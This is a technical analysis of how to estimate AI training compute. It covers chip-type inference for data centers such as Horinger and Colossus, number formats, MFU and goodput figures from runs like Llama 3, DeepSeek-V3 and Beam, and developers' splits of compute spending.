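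The fifth building could look the same from above as the first while doing ten times as much arithmetic. But the last two rows depend on TPUs that Google has not installed yet, and apparently on a continued rise in efficiency. If buildings 4 and 5 were only as efficient as building 3, the site would reach 421,000 H100e in 2028 instead of 904,000, with the same power forecast. More than half of the projected capacity comes from an assumption about future chips.

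### Inferring the chip from the owner and the opening date

Owners sometimes disclose their hardware, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2, but usually Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying. It dates the building's opening, goes back one quarter to allow for installation, and assumes the building holds the chips its owner was acquiring then. This method gives a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs for a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025.

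Epoch AI dated the building openings at Horinger from satellite images, in which spinning fans leave coloured ghosts and vapour from working cooling towers can be visible. Cottier and Bye then looked at Huawei's sales four months before each opening. They assigned mostly 910Cs and some older 910Bs to the first building, which opened in June 2025, and only 910Cs to the later ones. This gave a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Horinger would then have about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. That share is plausible for one of China's largest AI sites, but quite different chip counts would also be plausible.

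The estimate of 81,000 H100e has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, and the range includes uncertainty about power as well as chips.

#### The lag between sale and use

Chip makers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, but someone may still have to build the chips into servers, and the data center has to install and connect them. Epoch AI assumes this takes between 1.5 and 6 months, with a median of about 3, and acknowledges that detailed evidence is scarce. Its best reference is CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave once reported that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

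Even a short lag matters when purchases are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips worth about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which only 69% were running.

An average lag can also hide large differences between shipments. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry that stores two-thirds of its chips for a year and installs the rest immediately. Suppose the total stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have since 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The stock a year ago was then 40% of today's, and 60% of today's stock is running (one-third of today's stock, plus two-thirds of the 40%). Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give only 40%, a third too few.

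For a single site, the lag matters most when one chip generation replaces another. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. During such a transition, moving the purchase date by one quarter can change the inferred chip. Assuming GB200s at a site that holds H100s overstates its computing by 76%, and the opposite mistake understates it by 43%.

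#### Late deliveries, mixed fleets and swapped hardware

This method is hard to apply to buildings that opened in early 2025. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. A building that opened then might have held H100s its owner already had, or been partly empty.

Assuming a single chip type can misstate the computing at a site with a mixed fleet, such as Colossus 1. Epoch AI lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs there, based on company statements. The Blackwell GPUs are 13% of the chips but provide 28% of the computing. The site opened in September 2024, so an outsider would reasonably infer H100s and estimate 234,000 H100 equivalents for 340 MW, which is 15% too low. Assuming GB200s throughout would give 411,000, which is 49% too high.

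When Epoch AI temporarily lowered its power estimate for the site because of the removed chillers, it also cut its computing estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e. xAI may have had to switch some chips off, but there is no sign that it removed any. Estimates based on cooling equipment can also miss changes in computing that don't alter the cooling equipment outside. If an owner replaced H100s with GB200s using the same total power, computing would rise by 76%. The new racks would need liquid cooling inside the building, but the equipment outside could look much the same.

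Better information can change a computing estimate even without new construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that Horinger's projected computing fell from 168,000 to 141,000 H100e on 6 November 2026 because of a revised chip mix, while its projected power rose from 346 to 351 MW.

The errors are smaller for a company with many sites, because wrong guesses about individual buildings can partly cancel out. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's sales mix to convert OpenAI's reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices is 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, though, the spending-based estimate is 506,000 and the power-based estimate is 384,000, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

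### Estimates that depend on each other

Epoch AI's data center database and its chip ownership database can agree without confirming each other, because some of the ownership figures come from Epoch AI's analysis of the owners' data centers. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is true of its figures for xAI and partly true of those for Amazon. Using these figures to infer which chips the sites hold would be circular, so Epoch AI relies only on the independent parts of the ownership data.

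An outsider who combines the databases also has to be careful, because their figures may not be independent. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It used the size of this project to judge what share of Anthropic's computing ran on Trainium2, and calculated Anthropic's total from that share. It then noted that the total was consistent with the chips at New Carlisle and a second Amazon site. This check can reveal contradictions, but an error in the New Carlisle estimate would affect both the total and the chip count it was checked against.

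Huawei's numbers have a different weakness. Epoch AI starts from recorded revenue for most chip makers, but for Huawei it uses third-party estimates, and it is unsure whether these count chips sold or chips already in use. If they count chips in use, subtracting four months at Horinger allows for the delay between sale and use twice. The buildings would then have been filled from newer stock than the method assumes. This would mainly change the estimate for the first building, where the method found some 910Bs.

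### 16-bit and 4-bit numbers

So far, the comparison has used peak 8-bit speed. That suits most frontier training, but Epoch AI considers a format such as 4-bit integers more likely for inference. The next table shows the peak speed of one megawatt's worth of chips in each format, in petaFLOP/s (1e15 operations per second). The 4-bit column uses Nvidia's ratings of 1e16 operations per second for the GB200 and 1.5e16 for the GB300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists no 4-bit support for the H100, so the column uses that chip's 8-bit speed instead.

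| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 500 | About 1,000 (integers only) | No figure |
| H100 | 680 | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| GB300 | 1,130 | 2,260 | 6,770 |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 2,390 | 4,780 |

Per megawatt, the GB200 leads the GB300 by 6% in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but the GB300 leads by 41% in 4-bit. The H100 drops from a little over half of the best chip's computing per megawatt in 16-bit and 8-bit to a fifth in 4-bit. The choice of number format also affects comparisons between countries. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that unrestricted exports of the H200 to China would shrink the American computing advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt a 4-bit format.

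The Ascend 910C's rating of 0.76 H100e depends on 8-bit integers, because the chip has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent a much wider range of values. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek has converted its models to integers to run them on 910Cs, which works for inference. But a developer who trains in 8-bit floating point on an H100 would probably need 16-bit numbers on a 910C, and the H100's advantage per megawatt would then grow from 1.4 times to 2.7 times.

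Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950, does support 8-bit floating point, but it appears weaker than the older 910C when measured in H100e. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger includes about 76,000 chips of the 950DT version, which add about 37,000 H100e, or about 0.5 each, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. Yet Cunningham estimates that the 910C uses about three times as much energy as the 950DT to generate the same amount of text.

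### Memory, links and software

Two chips with the same H100e can also differ in how fast they get data to the arithmetic units. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference table of chip specifications, lists the same peak speed for the H100 and H200, so the 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1 count as 50,000 H100e. But the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and can transfer data to and from it 43% faster.

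Rental prices suggest that buyers care about more than these specifications. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* compares the H100 with AMD's MI300X, which has 1.32 times the 8-bit speed, 2.4 times the memory and 1.58 times the memory speed. Yet the MI300X rents for $1.16 an hour, or 88 cents per H100e, while the H100 rents for $1.55. Software is a likely reason, since SemiAnalysis considers the H100's software support the deepest of any AI chip.

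Epoch AI now has a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing grew only 2.6-fold. H100e can therefore be a poor guide to how many users a site could serve.

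Links between chips are harder to reduce to one number. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, SemiAnalysis says Huawei is arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia in linking many chips, because one Huawei system joins 384 chips and a GB200 rack joins 72. But Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, estimate that Huawei's links have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

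Huawei's CloudMatrix has a peak 16-bit speed of 300 petaFLOP/s and draws about 550 kW, while the GB200 rack has a peak of 180 petaFLOP/s and draws about 132 kW. The Huawei system therefore does only 40% as much arithmetic per megawatt.

### Training on Huawei chips

Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance in tests by DeepSeek. They convert this to 593 teraFLOP/s (5.93e14 operations per second), or about 80% of the 910C's 16-bit peak. That figure is 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, but they also cite benchmarks in which H100s reached only 700 to 750 teraFLOP/s. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 teraFLOP/s, or 56% to 60% of its peak.

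The largest known training run on Chinese chips is probably that of LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan disclosed that the run used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers from the memory size that the chips were 910Bs or something similar, and estimates that the run used 1.0e25 FLOP over about 33 days. By peak speed, 50,000 910Bs equal about 19,000 H100s. That many H100s could do the same arithmetic in about nine days, using 8-bit numbers at 35% utilisation without interruptions.

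A factor of two in that difference comes from the number format, because Cunningham appears to use the 910B's 16-bit speed. The rest comes from assumptions about utilisation and lost time. Meituan has not published the run's length or utilisation, so the run shows that training at this scale is possible on such chips but gives little evidence of how efficient it was.

Software is another drawback. Developers often describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and many Chinese teams use Ascend chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for large training runs. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were still saving Nvidia chips for their most important runs in 2026.

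Cunningham's model estimates that one GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten 910Cs for frontier training, whereas their H100e ratings imply 3.3. If the GB300 uses 8-bit numbers and the 910C has to use 16-bit ones, the GB300's peak speed is 6.6 times as high. Communication delays and failures would account for the rest of the gap. The estimate is rough because it comes from a model rather than matched training runs. By this estimate, the 440,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2 would provide about 32 to 40 times as much training compute as Horinger, compared with 14 times using H100e.

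## How much of a chip's peak speed becomes training compute?

Large training runs probably turn between 8% and 30% of their chips' peak 8-bit speed into arithmetic that the model requires. They also lose 5% to 30% of their time to failures and restarts. The earlier 1 GW example was based on 35% and no lost time, which is too optimistic by a factor of about two.

### What MFU counts

MFU compares the arithmetic a model requires with what its chips could have done at peak speed:

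> MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens / (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments the model trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four more are used to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

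Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Only these active parameters, along with those outside the experts that every token uses, count toward compute per token. DeepSeek-V3, described in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about 2.2e11 FLOP per token.

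The factor of six leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, give 2.17e16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The simple formula gives 1.99e16, and attention presumably accounts for most of the 9% difference. Developers also count attention in different ways. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives two MFU values for the same training speed, 43.7% and 38.9%. The higher value includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't need.

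Counting mistakes can be much larger. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the MFU that training software reported with readings from counters on the chips. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported an MFU of 54%, but the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that the experts worked on larger matrices than they did, and correcting the count lowered the job's MFU to 18%.

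### Where the rest of the speed goes

Even a chip that does nothing but multiply large matrices falls short of its peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a practical maximum of 794.5 teraFLOP/s for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, 80% of the official 989. One reason is that the chip slows down to limit its power and temperature. The official figure assumes a clock speed of 1,830 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1,352 MHz during one long matrix multiplication.

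Training loses much more time to chips waiting for one another. Developers often give each group of chips a few layers of the model, and data passes from group to group, so some chips are idle at the start and end of every step. For DeepSeek-V3, this idle time was 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step.

Mixtures of experts add other delays. Their experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens back and forth. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, estimates that this can take up to 60% of training time if engineers don't optimise it. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so the chips holding the less-used experts are idle some of the time. And each expert's matrices are often too small to use a chip fully. Matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, which uses all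 its parameters for every token, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

Recomputation also lowers MFU. Training reuses intermediate results from the prediction step, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard some and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them means repeating the whole prediction step, so the chips do about eight operations per parameter instead of the six that MFU counts.

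Engineers can recover some of the lost speed. The AI developer Reflection reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that replacing one routine cut the time per training step by 10%. The old routine had occupied parts of the chip that the communication software needed. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a tool that predicts MFU for each feasible way of dividing a model among chips. The tool requires the model's exact design, which outsiders rarely know.

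### The number format in the denominator

An MFU figure is hard to interpret without knowing the peak speed used to calculate it. An H100 that does 396 teraFLOP/s of useful work reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak, but only 20% of its 8-bit peak. Developers don't always divide by the peak of the format they use. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers but calculated its MFU figures of 43.7% and 38.9% from the 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak, they would be 22% and 19%.

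Pedersen and colleagues also followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that used a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit numbers alone while debugging. The GPUs did about as much useful arithmetic per second as before, but MFU rose because its denominator, the GPUs' peak speed, is lower for 16-bit numbers.

The earlier GB200 example uses the 8-bit peak, so its MFU must be measured against that peak too, even if the run uses 16-bit numbers. An MFU of 35% is realistic against the 16-bit peak, but multiplying it by the 8-bit peak would double the estimate of training compute.

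### Checking the formula on Llama 3

Meta has published enough about Llama 3 405B to check the formula. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8e25 FLOP and up to 16,384 H100s. Microsoft Azure's copy of Meta's summary of the model family, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B version.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
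|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic the model required | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| Arithmetic possible at 16-bit peak | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 × 9.89e14 | 1.10e26 FLOP |
| Share achieved over the whole run | 3.8e25 / 1.10e26 | 35% |

The first row matches Meta's total. The 35% includes time lost to failures, so it should equal MFU multiplied by goodput. Meta reports an MFU of 38% to 43% at different stages, and productive training more than 90% of the time. Using 41% and 90% gives 37%, or 4.1e25 FLOP, about 7% more than Meta's total. The gap may exist because Meta included attention in its MFU, or because the GPU-hours cover some work after the main run.

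The formula works well here, but the result depends on figures Meta published afterwards. An outsider who guessed 35% in 2024 would have been right if they applied it to the 16-bit peak, but applying it to the 8-bit peak would have given 7.7e25 FLOP, twice the true amount.

### Newer models and chips

The next table gives MFU against both peaks for Llama 3 and for newer models. The newer models are all mixtures of experts.

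| Model and chips | Number format | Type of evidence | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, up to 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | Stages of a whole run | 38–43% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 H800s | 8-bit | Test on the training cluster | 39–44% | 19–22% |
| Beam, 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | Whole run | 16% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | Short benchmark | 37% | 19% |
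| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB200s | 16-bit | Short benchmark | 34% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB200s | 8-bit | Short benchmark | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB300s | 8-bit | Short benchmark | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, 256 GB200s | 8-bit | Short benchmark | 37% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B, 256 GB300s | 8-bit | Short benchmark | 39% | 19% |

In the short benchmarks from Nvidia's Megatron Core report, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the GB200 made DeepSeek-V3 train only 22% faster, although it doubles the chip's peak speed. The chips finished their multiplications sooner, but the CPUs could not give them new work fast enough. The number format therefore affects training speed less than you would expect from the chips' peak ratings.

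Real runs are usually slower than these benchmarks. Nvidia's engineers tuned the settings and forced every expert to receive the same number of tokens, which doesn't happen by itself in training. They also counted more than six operations per parameter. Counting only six lowers the DeepSeek-V3 figures from 21% to 18% on the GB200 and from 25% to 21% on the GB300. However, Nvidia expects its software to keep improving, and the leading developers may have better software.

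DeepSeek's published total of 2.788 million GPU-hours can be used to estimate the share of peak speed achieved over a whole 8-bit run. Training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3e24 FLOP, which is 33% of what the H800s could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak and 17% at their 8-bit peak. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower links between chips.

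Beam is the best-documented recent run on Blackwell GPUs, and its MFU was far lower. Reflection reports 21% when training was running steadily and 18% on average, both relative to 2.25e15 FLOP/s, the 16-bit peak at a reduced power setting. Relative to the standard 8-bit peak of 5e15, the average is 8%. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so each chip does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. Beam was also Reflection's first openly released model, and a more experienced developer could probably do better, but the run shows that new chips don't guarantee a high MFU.

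Ordinary research jobs also tend to have a low MFU. Pedersen and colleagues found that 608 training jobs on H100s averaged 25% of the 16-bit peak, or about 13% of the 8-bit peak. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, while the nine largest, on 5,888 GPUs, averaged 14%. One research group ran all these jobs, and many were probably experiments that nobody had spent much time optimising, so they are weak evidence about a frontier run's MFU.

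### Failures, restarts and checkpoints

The chips in a large run usually work in lockstep, so one broken GPU can stop them all. Software then has to detect the fault, replace the server and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Goodput excludes the time spent restarting and redoing the work done after that checkpoint.

The loss can be approximated by a short formula:

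> Goodput = 1 − (restart time + half the time between checkpoints) / time between interruptions

A failure comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints, so each one loses half a checkpoint interval of work plus the restart time. With checkpoints every 30 minutes, a 10-minute restart and an interruption every three hours, that is 15 + 10 = 25 minutes lost out of every 180, and goodput would be 1 − 25/180, or 86%. More frequent checkpoints reduce repeated work, but saving them can also make the chips wait.

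During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Goodput was still above 90%, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes of training on average. Automation kept these losses small, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times.

Beam had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days and a goodput of 77%. Part of the loss came from the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Over the other 20.2 days, goodput was about 83%, and Reflection lost an average of 47 minutes per interruption. The median restart took only 9.7 minutes, so most of that lost time probably came from repeated work and a few long outages. Reflection then improved its fault detection and changed how often it saved checkpoints. Over the last 3.4 days, goodput was 92%.

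Restarts also lowered Beam's average MFU. After a restart, the run typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection includes this slow period in the average, which is why it was 18% rather than the steady 21%. Subtracting the slow period again after multiplying the average by goodput would count it twice. With 18% MFU and 77% goodput, the formula gives 3.6e24 FLOP for Beam's pre-training, compared with 3.3e24 from its parameters and tokens. The difference is about 9%, similar to the result for Llama 3.

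Goodput is more likely to be low at a new site. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of smaller language models, explains that a new cluster tends to have more faulty GPUs and needs more maintenance and testing. A few machines may cause many of the problems. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a model trained on 504 B200s, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators had to exclude a server. Goodput can improve quickly once staff find these machines.

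Larger runs are interrupted more often. At the Llama 3 run's failure rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 27 minutes. To keep goodput at 90%, the developer would have to lose less than 3 minutes to each interruption. Restarting the whole run from a checkpoint each time would be too slow, so developers need other methods, such as keeping spare servers ready. Partly for this reason, Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main run. No one has published a goodput figure for a run on 100,000 GPUs.

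Losses can be large on older and less standard systems. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that should have taken about 25 days but took 57, a goodput of 44%. For LongCat 2.0, which Meituan trained on Chinese chips, Cunningham assumes 40% to 75%, based on judgment rather than measurement.

Published GPU-hours can also exclude lost time. At the 272.8 billion tokens a day in DeepSeek's test, pre-training V3 would take 2.67 million GPU-hours without interruptions. That leaves about 120,000 of the published 2.788 million hours for later training and any downtime. Either the run lost very little time, or DeepSeek left out the lost hours.

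### Why reinforcement learning lowers MFU

The figures so far are mostly for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating the text of these attempts usually takes most of the time.

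In pre-training, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the text already exists. Inference generates each answer one token at a time, and its speed depends mostly on memory speed. Chips can generate many answers in parallel to do more arithmetic each time they read the parameters from memory, but each answer also takes up memory. Generation needs only about two operations per active parameter for each token because it doesn't adjust the parameters.

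Answers also differ greatly in length. According to Nvidia's Megatron Core report, the longest answer in a batch can reach 128,000 tokens or even a million, while the average is often a quarter to half of the maximum. If the next update has to wait for the longest answer, many chips sit idle. Reflection avoided some of this waiting by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. Its model also used software tools during the tasks, so some answers had to pause until a tool finished.

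Reflection ran reinforcement learning for Beam on about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks. For every GPU that updated the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others generated answers, so only about 16% to 20% of the GPUs were doing the kind of work that pre-training does. The reinforcement learning stage used about 2.2 times as many GPU-days as pre-training.

Reflection gives no MFU for the whole stage, and measurements from other developers are scarce. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, mostly against the 16-bit peak. Its appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. Together, the two reinforcement learning ranges correspond to 0.5% to 10% of the 8-bit peak. That span is very wide, but both ranges are lower than the one for pre-training.

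### How long a run lasts

Developers can finish the same training run sooner by using more chips, so an outsider can't infer a run's length from the chip count alone, and a short run may still use a lot of compute. Cunningham estimates that a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would need about 81,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips to finish pre-training in 30 days, or 27,000 to finish in 90. With 50,000 GB300s, pre-training would in theory take around five days.

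| Run | Chips | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 H100s | At least 78 days | GPU-hours divided by the largest chip count |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | About 57 days | GPU-hours divided by chip count |
| LongCat 2.0 | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | About 33 days | Cunningham's estimate |
| Nvidia research model | 6,144 GB200s | About 30 days | Logged training time |
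| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 22 days | Published |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | About 10,500 GB300s | About 28 days | Published |

Beam also spent about four days on an intermediate training stage, so its main stages add up to around 54 days. That is close to DeepSeek-V3's total, although more than half of Beam's time went to reinforcement learning.

None of these is a leading closed model from 2026, whose developers rarely publish this information. Erben and colleagues' range of two to four months is the best general estimate of how long leading runs last, and Llama 3 fits it. Runs can last longer when chips are scarce. The Salamandra team expected to train its 40-billion-parameter model for about 215 days. But a frontier developer that trained for that long would risk releasing a model already outdated by newer methods and chips.

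### Ranges for the formula

The ranges below are for a large pre-training run on H100s or Blackwell GPUs. They are judgments based on a few runs. The MFU row uses the chip's peak 8-bit speed.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 8% | 18% | 30% |
| Goodput | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Length | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |

For MFU, the low value is Beam's average. The central value lies between the 17% DeepSeek-V3 achieved over its whole run and the 21% the same model achieved in an 8-bit benchmark on GB200s. The high value is above Nvidia's best benchmark, 25%, to allow for better software and for models that use all their parameters. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% of the 16-bit peak for a small model on 128 H100s, equivalent to 28% of the 8-bit peak, so 30% would be an excellent result for a large run.

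The low value for goodput is somewhat below Beam's 77%, because bigger clusters have more failures and new ones have more faulty parts. The high value is slightly above the 92% that Reflection reached after its fixes. The central value of 85% is close to Beam's result excluding the days its cluster was used for other work, and a little below Llama 3's goodput.

The shortest length, 30 days, is near the LongCat estimate and the Nvidia run, and the longest is the top of Erben and colleagues' range. The central value, 60 days, is close to the totals for DeepSeek-V3 and Beam. This range is for guessing what a developer will do. For estimating what a site could do, it is better to choose a length and state it, since the owner can always decide to train for longer.

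With the central MFU and goodput, a 90-day run on all the chips of the 1 GW example site yields 2.0e27 FLOP instead of 4.6e27. Extensive reinforcement learning would lower the total further. If a developer split its GPU time between pre-training and reinforcement learning as Reflection did, and reached 18% MFU in pre-training and 5% in reinforcement learning, the average MFU would be 9% and the same 90 days would yield about 1.0e27 FLOP.

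## What share of the chips can go to one training run?

The estimate of 2.0e27 FLOP for the 1 GW site assumes that all 341,000 accelerators work on one training run for 90 days. Developers rarely use a site this way. They also use the chips to serve users and run experiments, and the owner may rent some to other companies. At three developers, final training runs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of research spending on compute. That share is averaged over a year, so a run can still use half or more of a site's chips while it lasts.

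The work of an AI fleet falls into six categories:

| Use | What the chips do | Evidence about its size |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Run finished models for customers | Spending at four developers |
| Experiments | Test ideas at smaller scale, or train models that nobody releases | Part of research spending, no separate figure |
| Generating training data | Write text for later models to learn from | Part of research spending, no separate figure |
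| Final training run | Train a model that the company releases | Spending at three developers, chip counts for a few runs |
| Other tenants | Whatever the renting company chooses | Rental contracts, Google's statements about its cloud business |
| The owner's other products | For example, choose advertisements and posts | Company statements, analysts' estimates |

Text generated during reinforcement learning counts here as part of the final run, as in Denain and Wu. Only text generated beforehand counts as training data.

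### Serving users and research

The next table divides spending on compute into research and inference. Research here means everything except serving users, so it includes the final training runs.

| Developer | Period | Research | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
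| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are the most reliable, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports. Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as the company's entire research compute spending. It estimates inference spending from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went to inference. Some of that money may have gone to other costs of serving customers, in which case research made up more than 60% of compute spending.

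OpenAI's 2024 inference figure is its reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion minus its spending on research compute. Its research share fell by about a third in one year, as its bill for serving users more than quadrupled, so a split from one year can be badly out of date the next.

OpenAI's split also leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI estimates that these could have increased OpenAI's fleet by as much as about 25%. Counting that many would lower the research share in 2025 from 50% to 40%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its figures already include them. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

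#### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's total compute bill has grown fast. The S-1 it filed in October 2026 reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion of that (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). An amended S-1 added the third quarter, when the expense reached $9.863 billion, more than in the whole first half and more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

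Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, points out that this expense covers more than serving customers. It therefore doesn't show how much went to inference, but it does set an upper limit. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion. If serving customers had still cost 60% of revenue, as in 2025, it would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. Inference must therefore have taken a smaller share of revenue than in 2025.

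The split depends heavily on the gross margin. If the margin was 60% and the rest of revenue paid for inference, serving users took $6.8 billion, or 69% of the compute expense. If the margin was 80%, it took $3.4 billion, or 34%. The research share could therefore be from 31% to 66%, so the 2025 share of 60% is still possible but could be about twice the true value.

### Final training runs

Most research compute goes to work that comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total research spending on compute at three developers:

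| Developer | Research spending on compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI share comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which put the cost of final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 at about $500 million. For the two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu took research spending from the share-sale documents and estimated the cost of each final run from its training compute:

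> Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A run of 1e24 FLOP on H800s at 25% MFU takes about 1.12 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for compute some months before releasing a model.

The MFU and the price are both uncertain. The same run is 4.7 times as expensive with an MFU of 15% and a price of $3.00 as it is with an MFU of 35% and a price of $1.50. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Each time, they used the same price for every model and tied MFU to common conditions, so an error in either would affect all the models together instead of partly cancelling out.

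MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one model, Hailuo 02, which generates video. Denain and Wu had to estimate its training compute, and their 90% interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, close to the other two. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves the cost of training Hailuo out of the final runs but still includes the research on it in the total. Z.ai's share may be slightly too high, because its research figure covers rented computing but not hardware the company owns.

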